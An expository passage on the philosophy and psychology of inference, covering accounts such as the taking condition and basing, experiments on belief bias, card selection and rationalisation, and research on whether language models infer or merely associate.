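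Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, argues that the taking condition is the wrong place to start. He thinks it looks plausible only because it is either impossible or seriously irrational to draw a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad, as in "My horoscope promises great things, so I'll pass the test, but that's a bad inference." He finds this fact puzzling because two judgements can contradict each other only if both have content, and an inference, being something a person does, seems to have no content for a judgement to contradict. In earlier work Boghossian said that inferring is following a rule, and that nothing more basic explains what following a rule is. Hlobil replies that it is just as irrational to follow a rule one thinks is wrong, so the same puzzle arises for rule-following. He does not claim to have solved it.

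McHugh and Way explain the absurdity without assuming that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. It is equally irrational to believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it. This cannot be because every belief comes with a further belief about the reasons for it, since then nobody could have one belief without having infinitely many. They conclude that inferring *commits* a person to the view that the premises support the conclusion, much as believing something commits her to its consequences, including those she has never thought of. This weaker claim explains the horoscope case and is consistent with the toddler case. McHugh and Way acknowledge that it leaves open what an inference is.

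### Basing a belief on a reason

The second half of the taking condition, that the person draws the conclusion *because* she takes the premises to support it, withstands these objections better than the first. A famous 1971 example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer shows why this half matters.

A lawyer is defending a man accused of eight murders. The evidence that his client committed the first seven is conclusive, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that the man is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated but valid line of reasoning which shows that the man is innocent of it. He understands the reasoning and can explain it to anyone. But the crimes are so horrific that the reasoning alone would not have persuaded him. If he lost his faith in the cards,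 he would go back to thinking his client guilty of all eight.

The lawyer has a good reason for his belief and can give it, but the belief seems to rest on the cards. *Basing* is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. Most philosophers think this relation is at least partly causal, so they would say the lawyer's belief is not based on his argument. But Lehrer thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent of the eighth murder, because he has a sound argument and appreciates its force, and that causal theories of knowledge must therefore be wrong.

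The lawyer takes the evidence to support his conclusion, but that is not why he holds it, so he does not meet the taking condition. His argument resembles the post-hoc trace for 17 × 24, except that he knows what convinced him and could say so.

Causation is not enough for basing either. Smithies cites John Turri's example of a man whose belief that the lettuce has wilted causes him, through a random fault in his brain, to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games. The first belief causes the second but is not his reason for it. Philosophers say that the cause must work "in the right way", but they have not agreed on what that way is.

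The taking condition was supposed to help here, but Boghossian admits that it does not solve the whole problem. Smithies imagines that the depressive takes his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that this taking triggers, by association, a belief that he is the King of Spain. He clearly has not inferred this belief. But association can also lead from the same taking to the belief about suffering. The man would then satisfy the letter of the condition without inferring anything.

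### Less demanding accounts

Other philosophers look for the difference between inference and association in how the mind processes information. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a transition from one mental state to another a *bare inferential transition* if it meets three conditions. Both states must be made up of parts, as a sentence is made up of words. A rule built into the mind must lead from states with the structure of the first to states with the structure of the second. And nothing else may intervene to cause the transition.

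A rule counts as built in if, other things being equal, a state that fits its "if" part always leads to one that fits its "then" part. A mind with modus ponens built in will go from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet" to "the streets are wet". It does not have to represent the rule, so it avoids the regress in Lewis Carroll's story, where the tortoise keeps asking for each step of inference to be added as another premise.

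Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to be aware of it. Flashing p made q easier for them to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. Mere association between p and q should have worked in both directions, so the result suggests that people can apply modus ponens without awareness.

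They also propose testing whether the transition responds to reasons. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Associations, however, do not respond to reasons. A person who once vomited after eating lutefisk may still feel sick at the smell, even after learning that poison was to blame. Only *extinction* and *counterconditioning* weaken an association. In extinction, one item keeps appearing without the other, as when a bell rings repeatedly and no food follows. In counterconditioning, one item becomes linked with something of opposite value.

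The account is less demanding than Boghossian's, but it has odd consequences. Someone who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" infers only if she also has the thought that red things are coloured. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that otherwise she is merely associating. They also have to rely on other people's theories to explain probable reasoning, such as the doctor's reasoning from her test results. On their account, a built-in rule can also be a bad one, as long as it is formal.

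The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a broader distinction. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a *content-specific* computation depends on what its inputs are about, as when a system has learnt to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A *general* computation applies the same procedure whatever the subject, as modus ponens does whether the argument is about bakeries or triangles. The depressive's habit is content-specific because it only takes him from thoughts about fun to thoughts about suffering.

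Cameron Buckner sets what he calls a lower bound for inference, low enough to include animals without language. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, which can kill with a kick, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learnt that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there compares the situation in front of her with earlier ones and judges which kind it is. She can be wrong, for instance if last night's storm left the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe's legs. Buckner regards such judgements of similarity as inferences, and thinks that no sharp line separates them from association.

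### Whether language models infer

On the most demanding accounts, language models probably do not infer. If inference is a transition between beliefs, a model without beliefs cannot infer, and philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. A trace may contain phrases such as "it follows that", which in a person would be good evidence of taking the premises to support the conclusion, but in a model show that it has learnt to write the words. Finding out whether anything like a taking guided the answer would require looking at what happened inside the network.

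Researchers have begun to do this. Millière and Buckner describe work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to track variables in simple programs. A program might set *a* to 3, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, and the network had to give the value of *c*. Early in training the network relied on shallow rules of thumb tied to particular content. Later it developed a mechanism that passed information from one position in the program to another, whatever the variables and values were. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by changing the network's internal states and observing the effects. By Shea's distinction this computation is general, and it is close to a bare inferential transition, though it may not be one if the network's internal states lack a sentence-like structure.

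That network was trained on a formal task, and models trained on ordinary text are messier. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner also describe, found that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere can override it. An argument such as "all birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, but its conclusion conflicts with what the model has learnt about penguins, so the model may fail to draw it, and people make similar mistakes.

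There may still be a rule despite the override. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish a missing rule from a *performance error*, in which another system interrupts the rule's normal operation. Kim and colleagues seem to have found something very like a performance error. Researchers could use that label to excuse every wrong answer, but they can guard against this by suppressing the interfering knowledge and checking whether the circuit then gives the valid conclusion.

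Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. They apply the test of what can change a transition, and consider four ways of changing a model's behaviour:

- **More pretraining.** A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will put "furiously" after "sleep". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the pair is rare, it will gradually stop. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as extinction.
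- **Fine-tuning on human ratings.** If people give low scores to the reply "that's a stupid question", the model learns to avoid it. They regard this as counterconditioning.
- **Changing settings.** Raising a model's "temperature" makes its choice of words more random. This does not act on any particular transition, so it reveals nothing about which kind it is.
- **Chatting.** A user can give a model reasons, and it often responds to them. Given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, it will complete 4 → 9, apparently by finding the rule *y* = 2*x* + 1.

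Gottlieb and colleagues grant that the last example does not look like associative learning. They reply that a reason can only move someone who believes it, that a model's beliefs (if it has any) must be stored in its weights, and that chatting leaves the weights unchanged. They also consider whether a reason in the chat might work by redirecting the model's attention. But they adopt Siegel's view that attention is rational only when an inference controls it, so this explanation already assumes that the model makes inferences.

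The argument depends heavily on where they locate beliefs. Their account of thinking counts passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. A prompt leaves the network's weights alone but changes its internal activity, which could carry something like a passing judgement. A model told that all bananas are red in a certain story can drop the step from "banana" to "yellow" for the rest of the conversation. A person who did this would pass the banana test. The variable-tracking network raises a similar difficulty. It learnt a general procedure through gradual adjustment of its weights, which Gottlieb and colleagues compare to conditioning, so how a system acquired a transition does not settle which kind of transition it is.

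Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, recommends dropping the word "reasoning" for language models. He describes a model as a *Markov kernel*, a function κ that assigns to each context *x* a probability distribution over what comes next. Logic appears only as approximate regularities in κ, which he proposes to measure in two ways. If *t* rewrites a context without changing its logic, the two distributions should hardly differ:

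V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here V is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. And if *y* follows from *x* by a rule such as modus ponens, the model should give it a probability close to 1:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

In the bakery example, with invented figures, a model reads that the bakery is open if the light is on, and that the light is on. It gives "open" a probability of 0.97 and "closed" 0.03, so δ must be at least 0.03. With the premises in the opposite order, it gives "open" 0.90 and "closed" 0.10. The distance between the two distributions is 0.07. Both measures would be 0 for a perfectly logical model, but Højer argues that nothing in a model's architecture or training objective forces them to be. Any logic in the output comes from regularities in the data, so he prefers the word "inference", in the statistician's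 sense of going from a sample to a prediction.

The two measures are useful, but the Markov description shows less than Højer wants. It also fits a pocket calculator, which gives the right sum a probability of 1. κ cannot be a table of memorised continuations, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 contexts of just 100 tokens, far more than any training data could cover. The network has to compute its probabilities, and one way would be to apply a general rule. Inferring that the network cannot be reasoning because it is a Markov process is a version of the redescription fallacy. Højer's wording could also confuse readers, since many philosophers use "inference" and "reasoning" interchangeably.

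Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, thinks it should be uncontroversial that language models infer. He counts a system as inferring if it regularly draws reasonably good conclusions across a wide range of subjects and does so by more than memorisation. In one example, he asked GPT-4 what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and it worked out which way the table would tilt. He also listed careful logic and mathematics among the models' weaknesses, but the proofs of 2026 have made that assessment out of date. His standard is reasonable for deciding whether a system can solve problems by drawing conclusions, but it does not show whether a particular answer rests on the reasons given for it.

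For this reason, Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, wants basing to be a separate requirement. He had language models tune compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations identified the right mechanism. When the models adjusted the settings used to train other networks, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both tasks. This shows that good explanations and good actions don't always occur together, but not that the actions weren't based on the explanations. People often act on false explanations and sometimes succeed.

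### What remains of the four requirements

None of these accounts requires a long series of steps. One premise and one step are enough, although Boghossian thinks that more steps are needed when the conclusion doesn't follow obviously from the premises. Nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, because nobody can see at once that it follows. The accounts differ more over the other three requirements.

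| Account | Step validity | Production | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking condition | The thinker must take the step to be good | Yes | Yes, at least on reflection |
| Inference without taking | Invalid steps are faulty but still inferences | Yes | No |
| Built-in logical rules | The rule must be formal but may be bad | Yes | No |
| General computation | The procedure must not depend on the subject | Yes | No |
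| Judgements of similarity | No logical rule needed | Yes | No |
| Lehrer's view of the lawyer's knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Lehrer's account doesn't require the reasoning to produce the conclusion, partly because he was describing what it takes to know something rather than to infer it. Most of the others don't require the reasoning to be stated. On the other accounts, a model that writes a flawless proof after its answer is settled has not inferred the answer from that proof, though it may have inferred it earlier, inside the network, from something it never wrote down.

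## How people reach conclusions

An inference can consist of a single step, so people could reason well without ever building a chain. But they do sometimes build one. To multiply 4,817 by 396 on paper, for example, people write down three partial products and add them up. Mistakes show that the total depends on the written lines, because if one partial product is 100 too high, the total will be 100 too high as well.

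Allen Newell and Herbert Simon looked for similar steps in thinking that people do not write down. From the 1950s they asked people to think aloud while solving logic exercises and puzzles, and recorded what they said. One puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. It can begin like this:

1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
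2. In the next column, L + L + 1 ends in R, so R is odd.
3. In the second column from the left, adding E to O gives O again. Either E is 0, or E is 9 and the column receives a carry. T is already 0, so E is 9, and the column passes on a 1.
4. In the left-hand column, 5 + G + 1 = R. G is at least 1, so R is 7 or 9. E is already 9, so R is 7 and G is 1.

Each step follows from earlier ones, and step 4 is impossible without them. The people Newell and Simon recorded found steps like these, but they also guessed at digits, ran into contradictions and went back. Newell and Simon drew each record as a branching diagram of what the solver knew at each moment, and many branches were dead ends. The list above leaves those out.

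People who think aloud may also leave out much of their reasoning. Harman doubted that anyone is ever conscious of reasoning itself, as opposed to some of its intermediate and final results. If he is right, the solver who announces that R is odd is reporting a result, and we still don't know how she got from one result to the next.

### Three theories of one syllogism

Psychologists have proposed very different answers to that question. Take a syllogism that Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave to students in Plymouth:

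No addictive things are inexpensive.
Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

The argument is valid, although few people believe the conclusion.

Lance Rips holds that the mind contains rules of deduction much like those in a logic textbook. Someone might be told that nothing is both addictive and inexpensive, and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Using the rules, they would pick one of the inexpensive cigarettes and give it a temporary name, *c*. Since *c* is inexpensive, it is not addictive, and since *c* is a cigarette, some cigarettes are not addictive. Each step applies a rule to a sentence-like thought. Problems get harder as they need more steps, or rules that people use less readily.

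According to Philip Johnson-Laird, people imagine situations in which the premises are true. They might start with a few inexpensive cigarettes that are not addictive and a few expensive things that are addictive. No cigarettes are addictive in this "mental model", so "no cigarettes are addictive" looks like a possible conclusion. But adding some expensive, addictive cigarettes makes that conclusion false while both premises stay true. "Some cigarettes are not addictive" remains true because every model includes the inexpensive cigarettes. In this account, a step builds or changes a model, and people make mistakes when they stop before finding a counterexample.

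Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think that everyday reasoning is about probabilities. Nothing inexpensive is addictive, so

P(addictive | cigarette) ≤ 1 − P(inexpensive | cigarette).

Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that 20 per cent of cigarettes are inexpensive. Then at most 80 per cent of cigarettes are addictive. Oaksford and Chater propose that people use shortcuts that usually give a probable conclusion, rather than calculating this. The main shortcut is to copy the form of the less informative premise. "No" statements carry little information, because most pairs of categories have no members in common (no cats are triangles). The shortcut therefore suggests "No addictive things are cigarettes", which does not follow from the premises. People can then fall back on a weaker conclusion, "Some cigarettes are not addictive", which does follow. On this account, each step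 applies a shortcut, and its result is not guaranteed to follow from the premises.

Only Rips's theory describes the kind of chain Descartes had in mind. In Johnson-Laird's theory, a person accepts a conclusion after failing to find a counterexample, but this guarantees validity only if the search was complete. The three camps still disagree after decades of experiments. Asking people how they reason won't settle the dispute either, because, as Harman points out, supporters of rules and of models both assume that the process is not fully conscious.

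### The same rule with different contents

In the 1960s, the English psychologist Peter Wason devised a test that suggests the subject of a problem affects how people reason about it. If people applied general rules of logic, the subject should make little difference. In the test, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

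The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In 1970 Johnson-Laird and Wason added up the choices of 128 people from several experiments with abstract versions of this task. Five people chose correctly, 59 picked the equivalents of A and 4, and 42 picked the equivalent of A alone.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine that they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for people and showed "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22". Of the 40 students, 29 correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of the 40 solved an abstract version.

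The two versions differ in their task as well as their familiarity. In one, people test whether a rule is true, while in the other they take the rule for granted and look for who might be breaking it. Oaksford and Chater also argue that choosing A and 4 reflects a sensible habit. Someone who wants to know whether mussels make people ill should ask people who ate mussels and people who are ill. Questioning the millions who feel fine would waste time, because hardly any of them ate mussels. That is a good explanation of why people turn over the 4, but with only four cards on the table, turning over the 4 cannot reveal a violation, while turning over the 7 can. Very few people seem to use the same procedure for testing conditionals whatever the subject.

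### Beliefs about the conclusion

The cigarette syllogism was part of a more direct test of step validity. Evans and colleagues had students read short passages, most of them prose on current affairs, and say whether a given conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true. Half the conclusions were valid and half were believable, in all four combinations. For example, the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is believable but invalid, because the same two premises about addictive things and cigarettes allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

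| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

Logic and belief both strongly affected which conclusions students accepted. In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The third experiment more strongly instructed students to answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed logically, but the bias remained. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, and the finding has held up well in later research. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that their 157 participants were slower and less accurate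 when validity and believability conflicted.

Forty-eight of the students thought aloud as they worked, and Evans and colleagues sorted the recordings by what each student mentioned first. Students mentioned a premise and then the conclusion only about a quarter of the time, though that is the order one would expect from the chain standard. More often, they talked about the conclusion without mentioning either premise, or started from the conclusion and went back to the premises.

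The order affected the answers. When a valid conclusion was unbelievable, students who talked only about the conclusion went with their beliefs 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for those who began with the premises. For invalid but believable conclusions, the figures were 73 and 54 per cent. Reasoning forwards therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. However, the order in which people mention things is imperfect evidence of the order in which they think of them. Even students who never mentioned the premises must have taken some notice of them, because they were more likely to go with their beliefs when those beliefs agreed with logic.

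One explanation of the pattern in the table is that people check the logic only when they don't believe the conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this the selective scrutiny account in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The recordings give little support to the simplest form of this account. When the conclusion was unbelievable, students went from it back to the premises in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent when it was believable. That gap is too small to explain the large differences in the answers.

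Outside the laboratory, paying attention to the conclusion is often wise. The woman at the locked bakery was right to doubt her premises when they implied something false. The students' answers were mistakes because they had been told to assume the premises were true, but the same habit is useful when people cannot be sure of the premises.

### Right answers before any deliberation

Many psychologists explain mistakes in reasoning with a *dual-process* theory, popularized by Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In its most influential form, fast intuition suggests an answer and slow deliberation may then correct it. People should therefore need some steps of deliberation to correctly answer problems designed to mislead intuition. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this prediction in *Fast logic?* by asking people to answer each problem twice, first immediately and then after as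 much thought as they liked.

They used syllogisms like those above and problems about proportions. In one of the latter, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person picked from it at random is "strong". The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers strongly favour an engineer. Bago and De Neys ran four experiments to make sure that the first answer really was intuitive:

- The first only told participants to give the first answer that came to mind.
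- The second set a deadline of three seconds. Other people had needed almost that long (2.9 seconds for the proportion problems and 2.6 for the syllogisms) just to read a problem and click on an answer.
- The third gave participants another task that used up the mental resources needed for deliberation.
- The fourth combined the deadline with the extra task.

Participants frequently gave the correct answer immediately and with high confidence, and the results hardly varied between the four experiments. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* summarises this line of research as showing that people seldom reach the correct answer to such problems, but those who do have often given it at the start.

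Each problem offered only two answers, so some guesses would be right, though guessing does not fit well with high confidence. People could also get the engineer problem right by noticing that 995 is a big number, which is a good cue but hardly logical reasoning. Bago and De Neys later studied a harder problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5. The seven studies in *The Smart System 1* (2019) again cast doubt on the idea that people must first correct an intuition to get the answer right. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) reviewed evidence from several fields and found no solid grounds for claiming that some kinds of response cannot be intuitive.

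Someone who gets the ball's price right at once can still write out the algebra afterwards. The algebra would be valid, but like a post-hoc trace, it would not be how they reached the answer. Steps may still have mattered earlier. A person who has solved many equations may see the result immediately because they practised the steps at school, even if they went through none of them in the three seconds before they clicked.

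### When the conclusion changes the evidence

In a legal dispute, unlike a puzzle or a syllogism, the premises are themselves in doubt. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied how people decide such a dispute by asking students to judge an invented libel case. A shareholder named Smith had posted a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, the company went bankrupt, and it sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message caused the collapse, whether Smith acted out of spite, and whether the Internet was more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which can't.

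Before they heard about the case, the students rated their agreement with similar claims, presented as unrelated questions, on a scale from −5 to 5. After reaching a verdict, they rated the claims again, now as arguments in the case. In the main analysis of 48 students, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Despite this near-even split, three-quarters of the students rated their confidence as 4 or 5 out of 5.

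The students' opinions had moved to fit their verdicts. On a scale where positive scores favour Quest, students who would later find for Quest averaged 0.37 at the start and those who would find for Smith averaged −0.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, and opinions had shifted on all six points. Some of this may be reasonable, because a judge who decides that the message was well founded has some reason to think better of Smith's motives. But whether Smith was spiteful has no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper, and opinions on those two points went from almost uncorrelated (0.03) to a correlation of 0.47.

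Holyoak and Simon tested whether people shift their opinions only after deciding, to make themselves comfortable with the decision. They told some students to hold off on a verdict until they had heard from another judge, and meanwhile asked which way they were leaning and had them rate the arguments. Most of the shift had already taken place. Six of these 30 students later changed sides, which suggests that the leanings were not yet firm decisions, though Holyoak and Simon left these six out of the main analysis. Because the students stated a leaning before they rated the arguments, the result shows only that opinions moved before the final verdict, not before any preference had formed.

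Holyoak and Simon explain the shift by *constraint satisfaction*, the process of finding a set of choices that fit together. Edge's *Constraint Satisfaction* gives the homely example of arranging bedroom furniture when a rickety headboard has to lean against a wall. In a computer model of a verdict, each claim is a unit with a level of activation. Links between units are positive if the claims support each other and negative if they conflict. In a typical version, the input to unit *i* is

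net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j, with w_ij = w_ji,

where *a_j* is the activation of unit *j* and *w_ij* is the strength of the link. The program updates all the units again and again until they settle. Because each link has the same strength in both directions, a verdict that gains activation also raises the evidence for it and lowers the evidence against it. No unit is a premise in the sense of staying fixed while the others change.

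The follow-up studies in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* found the same pattern of shifts when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed too. These results support Harman's picture of reasoning as the mutual adjustment of many beliefs. The shifts also make it hard for people to report accurately how they reached a verdict. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked 18 students to recall their original ratings. Those who had found for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but the actual average was −0.30. The sample was small and the comparison between the two groups just missed statistical significance, but people who misremember their initial views can easily give a false account of how they reached their conclusion.

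### People and models on the same problems

In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind reported that the large language models of the time, like people, were swayed by believable conclusions and did better on selection tasks when the rules were realistic. Those models had not been trained to write reasoning traces. Models now produce long proofs that computers have checked, so the finding is best read as a description of earlier models.

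Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a different contrast. They gave 313 people and 25 models short stories containing conditionals, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one story, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50. The lawn has not been mowed. Did Paul get €50? In another, she says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John is not hungry. Is there pizza in the oven?

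Neither answer follows logically. Mary did not say what would happen if the lawn stayed as it was, and Paul could have earned the money by cooking dinner. But people answered "no" about the money more than 88 per cent of the time, because they took Mary to mean "only if". They answered "yes" about the pizza 57 per cent of the time, because hunger does not affect what is in an oven.

Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept closely to the logical meaning of "if". Eight others read nearly every conditional as "only if", which gives the usual human answer about the lawn but wrongly implies that there is no pizza when John isn't hungry. Models trained to reason did no better than the rest, with average scores of 0.648 and 0.638. Morosi and colleagues scored answers by whether they matched the interpretation they expected of people, so a model that treated the question about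 the money as open lost the point even though it was logically correct. They tested the models in late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

The logical models did well by the standard of step validity, and most people failed it. But those people had probably understood Mary. Listeners have to use more than a speaker's words to work out what the speaker means, and an answer can be sensible without following logically from the words.

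### When writing out the steps does harm

Spelling out one's thinking can make it worse, which suggests that good thinking doesn't always come in steps. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face in writing. Of those who wrote a description, 38 per cent later picked him out of a set of photographs, compared with 64 per cent of those who did not. A large replication in 2014 found a smaller drop, of about 16 percentage points. People also tend to do worse at learning which strings of letters obey a hidden grammar if they try to work out its rules.

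In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse. In three of them, including the hidden grammar and recognising faces, prompting models to write out their reasoning lowered their scores considerably. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored up to 36 percentage points lower on the grammar task than GPT-4o, which answered directly. The other three tasks gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the harm to people comes from limits that models don't share, such as a small working memory. Faces and hidden grammars both depend on many small regularities that are hard to put into words, and a written description may draw attention to the few that are easy to state.

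Human reasoning is most like a chain when the premises are fixed, each step has a definite result, and people can write the results down or remember them, as in long multiplication and the DONALD puzzle. Training lets people reason this way about harder problems, which is why mathematicians can follow proofs that most other people could not. Recognising a face, working out what a speaker means and weighing conflicting evidence are much less like a chain. A judge can present a verdict as a series of steps from evidence to conclusion, but in Holyoak and Simon's experiments, the conclusion participants were forming had already influenced how they interpreted the evidence.

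## Rationalisation and the reasons people give

The students who judged the invented libel case could each have written an orderly opinion afterwards, with the evidence first and the verdict last, but it would have left out how their leanings had changed their view of the evidence. If people's stated reasons are often like this, people often fail the fourth requirement of the chain standard, that reasoners can say which steps led them to their conclusion. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s and have found some people who failed badly and others who knew very well how they had made up their minds.

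### Good reasons and real reasons

*Rationalisation* means giving reasons for a conclusion other than the ones that led to it. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) applies the word to actions. Someone acts first, then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. In one example, a man shoots someone and concludes from this that the victim had threatened his life.

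*Confabulation* is giving a false account of one's own reasons or experience while believing it to be true. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant because he is her ex-husband's cousin, but tells him the reason was his spelling. She is rationalising but not confabulating, because she knows the real reason. If she believed her own explanation, she would be doing both.

*Motivated reasoning* happens earlier, while a person is still making up their mind. A man who hopes his cough is harmless stops reading after one reassuring web page, but looks for flaws in an alarming one. If he later says that the reassuring page convinced him, he is right, but he has left out how his hopes affected what he read and how critically he read it.

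People also find sound justifications for things they already believe. Suppose a woman notices that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and guesses that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A week later she finds a proof. The formula holds for 1. If it holds for *n*, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so it also holds for *n* + 1.

By the definition above, she is rationalising, because she did not reach her conclusion by this proof. That seems wrong, because she has not misled anyone. The definition should add that a person who rationalises presents the reasons, openly or by implication, as the ones that led to the conclusion. Giving a proof does not imply this. If she told an interviewer that she had discovered the formula by expanding (*n* + 1)², she would be rationalising, even though the proof would be the same.

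The proof also changes the basis of her belief. Before she had it, she would have dropped the guess if the fourth case had not fit. Now she would assume that she had added up wrongly. Lehrer's lawyer also had a sound argument, but his belief still depended on the tarot cards. A justification found later may or may not become the reason someone holds a belief.

Suppose a judge rules for a tenant because he dislikes the landlord, then finds a statute and two precedents that support the ruling and writes a sound opinion. He is rationalising, even though every step is valid, because readers expect a judicial opinion to give the grounds on which the judge decided. If he believes that the precedents persuaded him, he is also confabulating. But if he read the precedents before he decided, and his dislike of the landlord made him find them more convincing, that would be motivated reasoning. His opinion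 would then be an incomplete account of how he decided, but not a false one.

Nobody could tell these possibilities apart by reading the opinion. It would help to know how the judge rules when the law favours a landlord he dislikes. An appeal court might well uphold the ruling, since the law supports it, but the next landlord would still have good reason to want a different judge.

### Experiments in which people gave the wrong reasons

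The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reports a survey in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked why they had chosen a pair, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewers asked about it directly.

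Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. In one of the planned studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this doubled the share of students who gave the answer the researchers were aiming for (here, "Tide"), from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

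In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and cold. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said that this had made them like him less. But these features were essentially the same in both versions, and most students who saw the warm one found them attractive. His coldness had made the students dislike his accent, and they had reported cause and effect the wrong way round.

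Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour using theories about what usually causes such behaviour, many of them widely shared, rather than a memory of what went on in their minds. On this view, their explanations are right when the theory happens to be right. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen most of the situations they studied because they expected people to explain their behaviour wrongly. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

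Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found a similar mismatch with Wason's card problem. Most people choose the cards mentioned in the rule, whether the rule is positive or negative. With the original, positive rule, they wrongly choose A and 4. But if the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side does *not* have an even number on the other, A and 4 are correct, because only a vowel with an even number would break it. In 1975 Wason and Evans gave the same people both kinds of rule and asked them to explain their choices. With the negative rule, people tended to say, correctly, that they were looking for cards that would break it. With the positive rule, they chose the same way but said they were trying to show the rule was true.

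People probably picked the cards named in the rule both times and then found a reason for their choice, since they are unlikely to have grasped the importance of counterexamples and forgotten it minutes later. In 1976 Evans and Wason gave several groups different answers to the problem, told each group that its answer was correct, and asked for an explanation. People readily explained whichever answer they had received and were confident in their explanations.

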